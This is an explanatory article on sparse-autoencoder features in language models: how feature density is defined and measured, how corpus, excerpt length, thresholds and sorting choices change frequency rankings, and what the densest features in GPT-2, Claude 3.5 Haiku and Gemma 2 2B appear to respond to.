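# The most frequently active sparse-autoencoder features in language models

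## What is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and when is one called dominant?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity in more readable units, called features. For each word or word fragment, the SAE converts a long list of numbers into a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge or a bug in computer code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave an early detailed demonstration on a language model with a single layer.

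Some sparse-autoencoder features are active far more often than others. Nearly all features are inactive on any given word, but a few are active on a tenth, a third or even half of the text the model processes.

### The activity that an SAE describes

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The bridge closed on Friday." typically becomes six tokens: *The*, *bridge*, *closed*, *on*, *Friday* and the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at *closed* can include the information that a bridge is what closed. Each layer also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a feed-forward network that transforms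 each token's vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out in their survey of the field, each part adds its output to what is already there:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The running total h is the residual stream, a vector kept for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix maps the final vector to one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means that token is more likely to come next. For example, weekdays and months should score high after *on*.

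A base model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. A chat model is a base model trained further on instructions and conversations, so it answers a question that a base model might continue with more questions. Chat input also contains special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Researchers train SAEs on the residual streams of both kinds of model, but the two usually process different text, so a feature that is common in one setting can be rare in the other.

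### Encoder, decoder and the cut-off between them

Bricken and colleagues assume that an activation vector is roughly a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of directions, each representing one feature. They look for more directions than the vector has dimensions because they suspect that models represent more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). With that many directions, many different weighted sums would give the same vector, so they make the problem tractable by requiring that only a few weights be non-zero.

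An SAE computes the weights and the sum in two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation vector at one token, for instance the residual stream at *bridge* after layer 12. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The dot product of x with a feature's row, plus the feature's entry in b_enc, is the feature's pre-activation. The function σ keeps some pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, which gives f(x), the list of feature activations. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder direction. The SAE scales each direction by the feature's activation, sums the results and adds the bias b_dec to get x̂, an approximation of x. A feature is any entry of the dictionary, whether or not it is interpretable, and many papers call it a latent.

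Training pulls in two directions. The reconstruction should be close to the original, which is easier with many active features, and the list of active features should be short, which makes it easier to read. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the usual training loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

where S penalises activity and the coefficient λ sets the price of it. They note that for a given training method and dictionary size one typically cannot gain sparsity without losing accuracy. The loss in accuracy is not small. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Whatever falls in the remainder belongs to no feature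 and so appears in no count of features.

SAEs differ mainly in the choice of σ, and the choice bears directly on how often a feature counts as active.

**ReLU** keeps every positive pre-activation and sets negative ones to zero. Early SAEs combined it with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of all activations. Because the penalty depends on the size of each activation as well as its presence, it shrinks all of them toward zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a second problem: ReLU keeps weak false positives. For example, the pre-activation for "bridge" may be high on bridges but sometimes slightly above zero on other words. Lowering the bias would remove these false positives, but it would also understate the activation on real bridges.

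**TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and discards the others. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* because it fixes the number of active features directly, with no penalty to tune and no shrinkage. The drawback is that an easy token, such as a full stop, gets as many active features as a hard one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which fixes the average number of active features per token but lets the number on any one token vary.

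**JumpReLU** gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest are set to zero, which removes weak false positives.

Whether a feature counts as active therefore depends on the SAE. Under TopK, whether a feature is active on *bridge* depends partly on how strong the competing features are at that token, while under JumpReLU it depends only on the feature's own pre-activation and threshold. In ordinary use, the outputs of all three functions are never negative, so representing a quantity that can vary in two opposite directions takes two features, called an antipodal pair.

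### Labels and interventions

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most strongly active and have a language model describe what they have in common. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Flash passages that activated a feature to different degrees, with the activation values rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and asked for an explanation. They then had Gemini Flash use the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. An SAE with random, untrained weights scored much lower but still clearly above zero.

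Labels made this way tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly, although it also covers many passages where the feature is inactive. Labels for very frequent features call for even more caution, because Templeton and colleagues found that text fits a feature's label less well when the feature is weakly active. A feature that is active on 40% of all tokens is probably well below its peak on most of them, so a label based on its strongest activations may describe only a small part of what it responds to.

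A label describes when a feature is active. Finding out what the feature does requires changing the activations and watching the output.

*Ablation* removes something from the activations. The simplest version sets one feature's activation to zero, which subtracts its decoder direction, scaled by its original activation, from x. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses a more thorough version that holds x's component along the decoder direction at a constant value. This also removes whatever other features with overlapping directions contributed to that component.

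*Steering* instead adds a feature's direction to the activations. Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping, which means fixing the feature at a chosen value. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Some of the evidence about frequent features comes from a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding one activation vector, it predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced for tracing computations from one layer to the next, the features at layer ℓ take their input from the residual stream there, with activations

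a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and each can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is the sum of contributions from all layers up to it:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

On the order of a hundred of these features are active at each token position. Each is either active or zero on a given token, so one can count how often it is active, as with an SAE feature.

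### Density and L0

A feature's density is the fraction of tokens in a stated corpus on which it is active. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The table of activations shows how the two are related, using an invented dictionary of four features applied to the example sentence.

| Feature | The | bridge | closed | on | Friday | . | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content word | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3/6 |
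| Early in the sentence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 |
| Bridges | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Days and dates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2/6 |
| Number active | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |

Nine cells are non-zero. Counting them by column and dividing by six tokens gives an L0 of 1.5. Counting them by row gives the four densities, and these also add up to 9/6, or 1.5. The same holds for any SAE. Write A_i(t) = 1 if feature i is active on token t and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the density of feature i over T tokens. Then

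L0 = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i A_i(t) = Σ_i (1/T) Σ_t A_i(t) = Σ_i p_i

The densities of all features sum to L0, provided that both counts use the same tokens.

A feature's density can be compared with the average density, which is the L0 divided by the number of features. For an SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 80, the average is 80/16,384, or about 0.49%. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of about this size and sparsity on the chat model Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. In such an SAE, a feature with a density of 40% is active about 82 times as often as the average feature. A hundred features with a density of 20% each would make up 20 of the 80 features active on an average token, so 0.6% of the dictionary would account for a quarter of all activity.

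The sum also limits how many features can be frequent. Researchers, including Sun and colleagues, often call a feature dense if its density is above 10%. With an L0 of 80, fewer than 800 features could be dense, even if no other feature were ever active. Actual counts are far lower. In the SAEs of about 131,000 features that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the base model Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06% of features (fewer than 80) were active on more than 10% of tokens.

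A fixed density threshold is stricter for some dictionaries than for others. The smallest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about a million features and an L0 below 300, so on average a feature was active on under 0.03% of tokens. To count as dense, a feature would have to be active at least about 350 times as often as the average.

### Four senses of "dominant"

Researchers usually call a feature dominant, or a top feature, when it has high density, meaning it is active on many tokens. They may also use these terms for a feature that is active in many conversation turns, reaches large activation values, or has a large effect on the output. A feature that meets one of these criteria may not meet the others.

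For turns, the measure is turn share, the fraction of conversation turns in which a feature is active at least once. If every answer is 300 tokens long and a feature is active once in each, on the first word, its turn share among answers is 100%, but its density over their tokens is 0.33%, below the average in the worked example. Density can also be higher than turn share. If 5% of the answers are long programs that contain 40% of all the tokens, a feature active on every token of code and nowhere else has a density of 40% and a turn share of 5%.

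A feature's density also depends on which kind of response is counted. Suppose refusals make up 2% of a chat model's output, and a feature is active on half of the tokens in them and on none elsewhere. The feature is very dense within refusals, but its density over all tokens is 1%, a tenth of the usual threshold. Showing that a feature is frequent in refusals therefore doesn't show that it is frequent overall, or the reverse.

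Magnitude is the size of the activation when the feature is active. In the invented table, the feature for bridges has the largest value and the lowest density. A feature adds its activation times its decoder direction to the reconstruction, so a rare feature with a large activation can account for most of the vector at a particular token.

A feature's effect on the output, which ablation measures, can differ greatly from how strongly the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which should be completed with "Sacramento". They then ablated each active feature in turn and measured the change in the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, roughly what one would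 expect if the model works through the intermediate steps. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most strongly active across the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Of the ten most strongly active features, three were among the ten with the largest effect.

Templeton and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. It also compares magnitude with effect on a single prompt, so it does not measure how well density predicts effect. They got a partly similar result with a simpler prompt, in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete how he feels. The two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When features were ranked by average activation, excluding several that responded strongly to the start-of-sequence token, the one for wanting to be alone was still first, but the next two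 were a feature for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and a feature for the word "alone".

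## How is a frequency ranking made?

Ranking features by frequency takes little machinery. A researcher runs text through the model, feeds the activations from one layer to the SAE, counts the tokens on which each feature is active, and sorts the features by their counts. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the procedure in a footnote, with a suggested sample of 100 million tokens. Written out, the estimated density of feature i is

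p̂_i = Σ_t m(t) · [f_i(t) > θ] / Σ_t m(t)

The sums run over all tokens t in the sample. The bracket equals 1 if the feature's activation f_i(t) is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The factor m(t) is 1 for tokens the researcher includes and 0 for the rest. The result depends on the SAE, the text, m and θ, so different choices can rank the same model's features differently.

### Model, layer and SAE

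A ranking covers the features of one SAE, trained on one layer of one model. The layer matters because the information in the residual stream changes with depth. Sun and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, an open base model from Google, and found a larger share of dense features in the last two layers than in the middle ones.

A frequency ranking depends on the SAE as well as the layer. Neuronpedia, a website with a page (a "dashboard") for each feature of many public SAEs, hosts one SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features and an average L0 of 78, and another with 65,536 features and an average L0 of 128. The average density is 0.48% in the smaller SAE and 0.20% in the larger one, so a feature with a density of 1% is about twice as frequent as the average feature in the smaller SAE and five times as frequent in the larger one. The same index number also doesn't identify the same feature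 in both SAEs, so comparing their rankings first requires matching their features.

### Corpus and excerpt length

If a corpus mixes several kinds of text, a feature's density is the average of its densities in each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the tokens. A hypothetical feature that is active on 60% of the tokens in computer code and 1% of other tokens has a density of about 4% in a corpus with 5% code. In a corpus with 30% code, its density is almost 19%, which makes it a dense feature, although the model and the SAE are the same.

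Real counts differ widely in both the kind and the amount of text:

| Source of the count | Model | Text | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 | SlimPajama (web text, books, code) | 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens |
| Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | The Pile (web text, books, papers, code) | 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens |
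| Neuronpedia | Gemma 3 27B, chat version, layer 31 | Chatbot conversations (lmsys and oasst1) | 238,145 excerpts of 512 tokens, up to 122 million tokens |
| Sun and colleagues, own TopK SAEs | Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 | C4 (web text) | 100 million tokens |

The settings vary even within one collection of SAEs. The wider SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B has a dashboard sample of 24,576 excerpts, a third fewer than the SAE for layer 12.

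Excerpt length matters most for features that track position, because the model receives only the excerpt and position is counted from the excerpt's first token. Suppose one feature is active on the first 64 tokens of any input and another is active from the 201st token onward. Lengthening the excerpts from 128 to 1,024 tokens lowers the first feature's density from 50% to 6% and raises the second's from zero to 80%.

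This could have affected published results. Sun and colleagues took their densities for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, from Neuronpedia. If the dashboards already used 128-token excerpts at the time, a feature that becomes active only after the 128th token would have had no recorded activity, so the study could not have included it as a dense feature. Sun and colleagues later tested for position tracking on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, but only among the features they had already selected.

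Short excerpts also remove context that some features depend on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut passages down to the token where a feature was active and the ten tokens on either side. Many features were then no longer active on their own examples. The first few tokens of a 128-token excerpt have just as little text before them.

### Which tokens count

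Software often fills short texts with padding tokens so that all inputs have the same length. If these tokens are counted, features that are active on them move up the ranking for reasons unrelated to the text. If no feature is active on padding, counting it lowers every density by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged.

The effect of the first position on a ranking depends on the length of the excerpts. Many models expect a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of each input. If every 128-token excerpt begins with one, BOS makes up 1/128 of the sample, and a feature that is active only on BOS has a density of 0.78%. That is above the average of 0.50% in the layer-12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which has 16,384 features and an average L0 of 82. In 1,024-token excerpts, the same feature would have a density of 0.10%, well below the average. Neuronpedia's search page lets users show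 or hide BOS, set a density threshold, and sort by frequency, maximum activation or density.

Researchers must also decide whether to count the turn markers in chat input. If each turn has 100 tokens of content and five markers, a feature that is active only on the markers has a density of 4.8% and a turn share of 100%. Both fall to zero if the markers are excluded. A researcher studying what the model represents while it writes an answer should exclude them, but one studying how the model tracks whose turn it is should keep them.

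### How active is active?

Most frequency counts use θ = 0, so they include every positive activation. This criterion is stricter for a JumpReLU SAE than for a ReLU SAE, because JumpReLU's learned thresholds have already removed weak false positives.

A higher θ favours features that are active rarely but strongly. Neuronpedia lists feature 2291 in the layer-12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B as active on 60.219% of tokens. Its automatic labels describe LaTeX notation, section headings and technical symbols, which can hardly make up 60% of the Pile, so the labels probably fit only the strongest activations. If θ were high enough to count only those, the feature's density would fall, perhaps to a small fraction of its current value.

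A feature's decoder direction can also carry information on tokens where the feature is inactive. For this reason, Sun and colleagues looked for position features by projecting the residual stream onto each decoder direction instead of using feature activations. The projection gives a value at every token, whether or not it exceeds the JumpReLU threshold. A count of active tokens leaves out the signal below that threshold.

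### Three features in three orders

The last choice is what to sort by. Imagine a sample of ten conversation turns with 100 tokens each, 1,000 tokens in all, and three features:

| Feature | Where it is active | Strength | Density | Turn share | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 tokens of every turn | 6 | 8% | 100% | 480 |
| B | 90 tokens of one turn | 10 | 9% | 10% | 900 |
| C | 40 tokens of every turn | 1 | 40% | 100% | 400 |

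Ranking by density gives the order C, B, A. Ranking by turn share puts A and C in a tie for first, with B last. Ranking by summed activation gives B, A, C. Averaging each turn's maximum activation over turns would put A first, with B and C tied for second.

All of these orders are correct, but they measure different things. C might be a grammatical feature that is weakly active throughout every answer, A might be a formatting feature that is active at a few line breaks in each answer, and B might be a feature for the topic of a single conversation. The earlier choices also affect the ranking. With θ = 2, C drops out, and if A's eight tokens are all turn markers, excluding turn markers removes A.

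Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to shrink real SAEs by keeping only their most important features. They sorted the features by either density or mean squared activation, kept the top of each list and measured how well the remaining features reconstructed the model's activations. Sorting by mean squared activation gave the better reconstruction at every size they tried. In the example, the mean squared activations are 9.0 for B, 2.9 for A and 0.4 for C, so this method would remove C first, even though C is by far the most frequent feature. Density is therefore a poor guide to how much a feature contributes to the reconstruction.

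### Sampling error

A density from a sample is an estimate. If the tokens were independent draws, its standard error would be

√(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the density and n the number of tokens. For feature 2291, with a density of 60.2% over 4.7 million tokens, this gives about 0.02 percentage points. A rarer case is feature 2699 in the layer-31 SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, for which Neuronpedia shows a density of 0.168%. Over 3.1 million tokens that is about 5,300 active tokens, with a standard error of 0.002 percentage points. The error is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the density (1.4%, compared with 0.04% for feature 2291).

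These figures are too small, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If one token belongs to a recipe, so does the next, and a feature that responds to recipes is active on both or neither. A thousand tokens from one recipe therefore contain much less information about the feature's density than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents.

Sun and colleagues measured how strongly the activity of dense features clusters in consecutive tokens. For each feature, they divided the average length of its unbroken runs of activity by the average expected if it activated independently on each token at the same overall rate. That expected length is 1/(1−p) tokens for a feature with density p, or 2.5 tokens at a density of 60%. Some features in the middle layers stay active much longer, often for as long as the text stays on one subject.

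A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If a sample consists of excerpts of m tokens, and ρ is the average correlation between a feature's activity at two tokens of the same excerpt, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 128-token excerpts and a modest ρ of 0.1, the variance is 13.7 times as large as for independent tokens, and the standard error is 3.7 times as large. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, each excerpt is either entirely active or entirely inactive, so the 4.7 million tokens give only as much precision as 36,864 independent ones. The standard error for feature 2291 would then be 0.25 percentage points, which is very small compared with a density of 60%. For the densest features on a dashboard, the choice of corpus is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than sample size.

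The formula can understate the error when the sample contains few conversations. In the example with ten turns, it gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for B's density of 9%. But all of B's activity comes from one turn, and the spread between the ten turns gives a standard error of 9 points. B ranks above A only because of a single conversation. Computing the error from the spread between turns or documents avoids this problem if the sample has enough of them.

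### The shape of the distribution

Sorted by density, the features of an SAE form a steep curve, with a few very frequent features at the top and a long tail of rare ones. Several researchers have compared this curve to Zipf's law, the observation that the r-th most common word in a language is about 1/r times as frequent as the most common one. Zipf's law is a case of a power law,

p_r = C / r^α

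with α close to 1. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope −α.

Peter and Søgaard fitted such lines to three TopK SAEs with roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features, using 100,000 tokens. The slopes lay between −1.00 and −1.20, and the fits explained 86.8% to 88.7% of the variance. The middle of each curve was close to a power law, but the rarest features were much rarer than the line predicts.

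Some of that drop may come from the sample, since a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. But Ayonrinde found a similar drop in SAEs that Gao and colleagues released. A Zipf curve fitted those SAEs' feature densities very well overall (R² = 0.982) and almost perfectly between ranks 100 and 20,000 (R² = 0.996), but densities beyond rank 20,000 fell well below the curve. Ayonrinde suggests that training causes the drop, because a feature that is rarely active receives few updates, so it stays less useful than its competitors and becomes rarer still, until it is never active. If this is right, part of the tail reflects how SAEs learn rather than how often the corresponding concepts occur.

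At the top, a pure power law is often impossible. Densities have to add up to L0, and none can exceed 100%. For 16,384 features with an L0 of 82, a power law with α = 1 would give the most frequent feature a density of about 800%, and the first seven ranks would all be above 100%. The real curve has to be flatter there. Ayonrinde allows for this by adding a constant to the rank:

p_r ∝ 1 / (r + β)^α

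For SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, the best values were α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. On this curve the most frequent feature is only 2.2 times as frequent as the tenth, while Zipf's law would make it ten times as frequent. Activity is still very concentrated, since the curve would give the top 100 features in a dictionary of 32,768 roughly a third of the total. An interpretability score averaged over features can therefore differ considerably from one that weights each feature by its density.

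*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on models that represent text for search engines. The SAEs had 32,768 features, with 16 active per token. Over a large collection of web passages, the distribution of feature frequencies was roughly Zipfian but "not a perfect fit". A group of saturated features, present almost everywhere, ranked at the top, and below them the curve fell less steeply than it does for words.

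Some Zipfian curves in this literature were assumed rather than measured, so they aren't evidence that feature frequencies follow a power law. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations in which the frequencies of 16,384 features were set to follow a power law, with an exponent of 0.5 and a maximum density of 40%, partly because of Ayonrinde's result. A high R² is also weak evidence, because sorted values always fall smoothly and other skewed distributions, such as the log-normal, can look almost straight on logarithmic axes over a wide range. The power law describes the middle of the ranking well but fails at both ends, including the end with the most frequent features, so a fitted curve can't replace counting those features directly.

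### Occurrences that the count misses

A feature whose strongest examples all mention watermelons may be inactive on many other mentions of them, so its density may not match how often watermelons appear in the corpus. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it is active on text resembling its own examples, and they measured it in four steps.

1. They searched 2 million tokens, in sequences of 128, for passages on which the feature was active, and kept 15 of them, mostly the strongest.
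2. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They ran the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. They recorded the fraction of new texts on which the feature was active.

The language model never saw a verbal label for the feature, so a bad label could not be mistaken for a missed detection. Because the procedure needs examples, Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 in the sample. They also dropped features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million.

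Among the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. To rule out bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini as the cause, human judges compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature. They also rated passages that had activated the feature, without knowing which kind of text they were rating. They found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the feature.

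What this does to a ranking follows from a short calculation. Let c be the fraction of tokens on which a concept occurs, s the fraction of those on which its feature is active, and q the fraction of the feature's active tokens that really do show the concept. The tokens with both the concept and an active feature make up c·s of the corpus, and also p·q, so the feature's density is

p = c · s / q

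When q = 1, a feature with s = 0.5 for a concept that occurs on 2% of tokens has a density of 1%. A feature with s = 0.9 for a concept that occurs on 1.5% of tokens has a density of 1.35%, so it ranks higher. The sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured is only a proxy for s, because they scored whole texts and favoured strong examples. Sensitivity would probably be lower for weak or borderline occurrences.

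Sensitivity also varies between SAEs. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given size, it was higher when more features were active per token. One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a mathematics feature can stay inactive on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature is active, so the mathematics feature's count understates how often mathematics appears.

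The same problem appears in artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared each SAE feature with the true feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which combines s and q into one number between 0 and 1. Even the best SAEs averaged only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97. Raising L0 increased s and lowered q. Both changes raise p, so an SAE with a higher L0 has higher densities for the same underlying concepts.

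Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between sensitivity and frequency among the features they tested. Misses therefore seem to reorder the ranking more than they systematically favour common or rare features. This may not hold for dense features, because the average feature in the SAE they used is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Testing sensitivity also requires examples that share a recognisable property. For a feature that is active on half of all tokens, it is often unclear what that property is, and so what would count as a miss.

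## Which features come out on top on ordinary text?

Several research groups have tried to work out what the most frequently active features in their models respond to. Their lists cover different models, and one ranks the features of a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE, so the kinds of feature that recur matter more than the exact order. Three kinds recur: features for position in the text, for sentence and paragraph boundaries, and for word class. But even in Gemma 2 2B, where the tests have been most systematic, more than half of the dense features remain unexplained.

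### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is now mainly of historical interest. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest features of several SAEs for its layer 8 by hand. The SAEs differed in size and training, but the same features kept appearing near the top:

| Place in the ranking | Density | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 40% | Increasingly towards the end of the input |
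| Second | about 35% | Increasingly towards the beginning of the input, except on the first token |
| Third | about 30% | Strongly on the first token, weakly on many others |
| Further down | about 20% | Strongly on repetitive sequences such as dates, chapter numbers or chess moves, weakly on other text |

The two most frequently active features each cover a different range of token positions in the input. Gao and colleagues think both would be active on even more tokens if TopK did not discard their lower values. Near the middle of the input, neither feature has a high pre-activation, so stronger features probably take the k available places. The densities of 40% and 35% therefore depend partly on k.

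The third feature's label describes very little of its activity. On the first token, its activation is large and nearly constant, usually between 14.6 and 14.8. But the first token is only 0.78% of a 128-token excerpt, so a feature with a density of 30% would have about 97% of its active tokens elsewhere. The third feature's activation is much weaker on those other tokens, and Gao and colleagues saw no pattern in them. They suspect interference. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as the vectors at other tokens. Another token's vector may activate the feature weakly if it points even slightly in the same direction.

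The repetition feature has the same problem, since most of the tokens in a random sample of its activations had nothing to do with repetition. Of the four labels, only the two for position seem to describe most of the activity that ranks their features near the top.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Brian Chen and Joshua Batson published the second list in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of informal research notes. They looked at the ten densest features of a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, although researchers at the company had often assumed that such features were noise. The densest was active on content words, and the second densest on tokens that were unlikely to end a sentence. The fifth responded to newlines, the eighth to commas, and the ninth to places where a sentence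 or clause could end.

Chen and Batson were surprised to find features this general in such a large dictionary. Larger dictionaries tend to split a general feature into more specific ones, so a comma feature might have become separate features for commas in lists, in dates and before quotations. The general features remained, which Anthropic treats as a reason to suspect that all ten have an interpretable role, including the four that nobody could interpret.

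That inference is plausible for commas but weaker for the other four. Splitting a feature helps training only if the specific versions reconstruct the model's computation better. If a comma contributes much the same thing everywhere, one feature reconstructs it as well as ten would, and only one is active per comma either way. An uninterpreted feature may likewise remain unsplit because one direction helps reconstruct many tokens, even if those tokens share no property a person could name.

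In a dictionary this large, a feature can also rank near the top without reaching the usual 10% threshold. If commas make up one token in twenty, a feature active on every comma and nothing else has a density of 5%, about 15,000 times the average.

### Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues replaced inspection by eye with automated tests. They took the dense features of Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, and looked for a measurable property that would define each class. Four of their classes are:

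| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from a text boundary | above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful word | How well word class predicts whether the feature is active (AUC) | above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | at least 90% |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | above 0.75 |

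Two more classes are features linked to the uncertainty of the model's prediction and features that seem to follow the current topic of a passage.

#### Position

A position feature should rise or fall steadily with the distance from some boundary. To measure this, Sun and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its place in the sorted order and then correlates the places. For n tokens without ties, it is

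ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a token's two ranks. Suppose the six tokens after a full stop have projections of 9, 7, 8, 4, 3 and 1 onto a feature's decoder direction. Sorted from lowest to highest, these have ranks 6, 4, 5, 3, 2 and 1, while the distances from the full stop have ranks 1 to 6. The squared differences add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/210, or −0.94. This feature is strongest at the start of the sentence and then fades. Because the measure uses only ranks, the decline need not follow a straight line.

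The distances are measured from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the input, which approximate the starts of the sentence, the paragraph and the whole context. In layer 5, feature 4341 is strongest at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences, and feature 8680 is strongest at the beginnings of paragraphs. Adding extra newlines just for formatting did not affect feature 8680, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character. Feature 697 in the same layer tracks position in the whole input.

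The cut-off is fairly lenient. At a correlation of 0.4, position accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a feature can pass while mostly reflecting something else. The sentence and paragraph classes are also hard to separate. A new paragraph usually begins just after a full stop, so a feature that correlates with one distance tends to correlate with the other.

The test can also miss position features, such as the first-token feature in GPT-2 small. A signal that is high on the first of 1,024 tokens and flat on the rest has a rank correlation with position of only about 0.05 in absolute value. Spearman's measure detects steady trends, so it would also miss a feature that peaks in the middle of a sentence.

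#### Word class

For word class, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech label. They measured how well the labels predicted a feature's activity with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, counting a tie as half. A useless predictor has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Here the score is simply 1 if a token belongs to the word class and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula reduces to

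AUC = ½ (1 + a − b)

where a is the share of active tokens that belong to the class, and b is the share of inactive tokens that do.

Most single parts of speech, such as verbs, articles or prepositions, predicted activity poorly. Nouns and proper nouns together did better, as did a broader group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Sun and colleagues call meaningful words. For many dense features in the early layers, this broader group predicted activity with an AUC of about 0.8. They chose it after narrower categories had performed worse, so the figure may be slightly too high.

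Even an AUC of 0.8 leaves a lot unexplained. If a feature is active on 200 of 1,000 tokens, and 190 of the active tokens and 280 of the 800 inactive ones are meaningful words, then a = 0.95, b = 0.35 and the AUC is 0.80. The feature is almost never active on other words, but it is also inactive on 280 of the 470 meaningful words. Word class can't explain why it is active on some meaningful words and not others.

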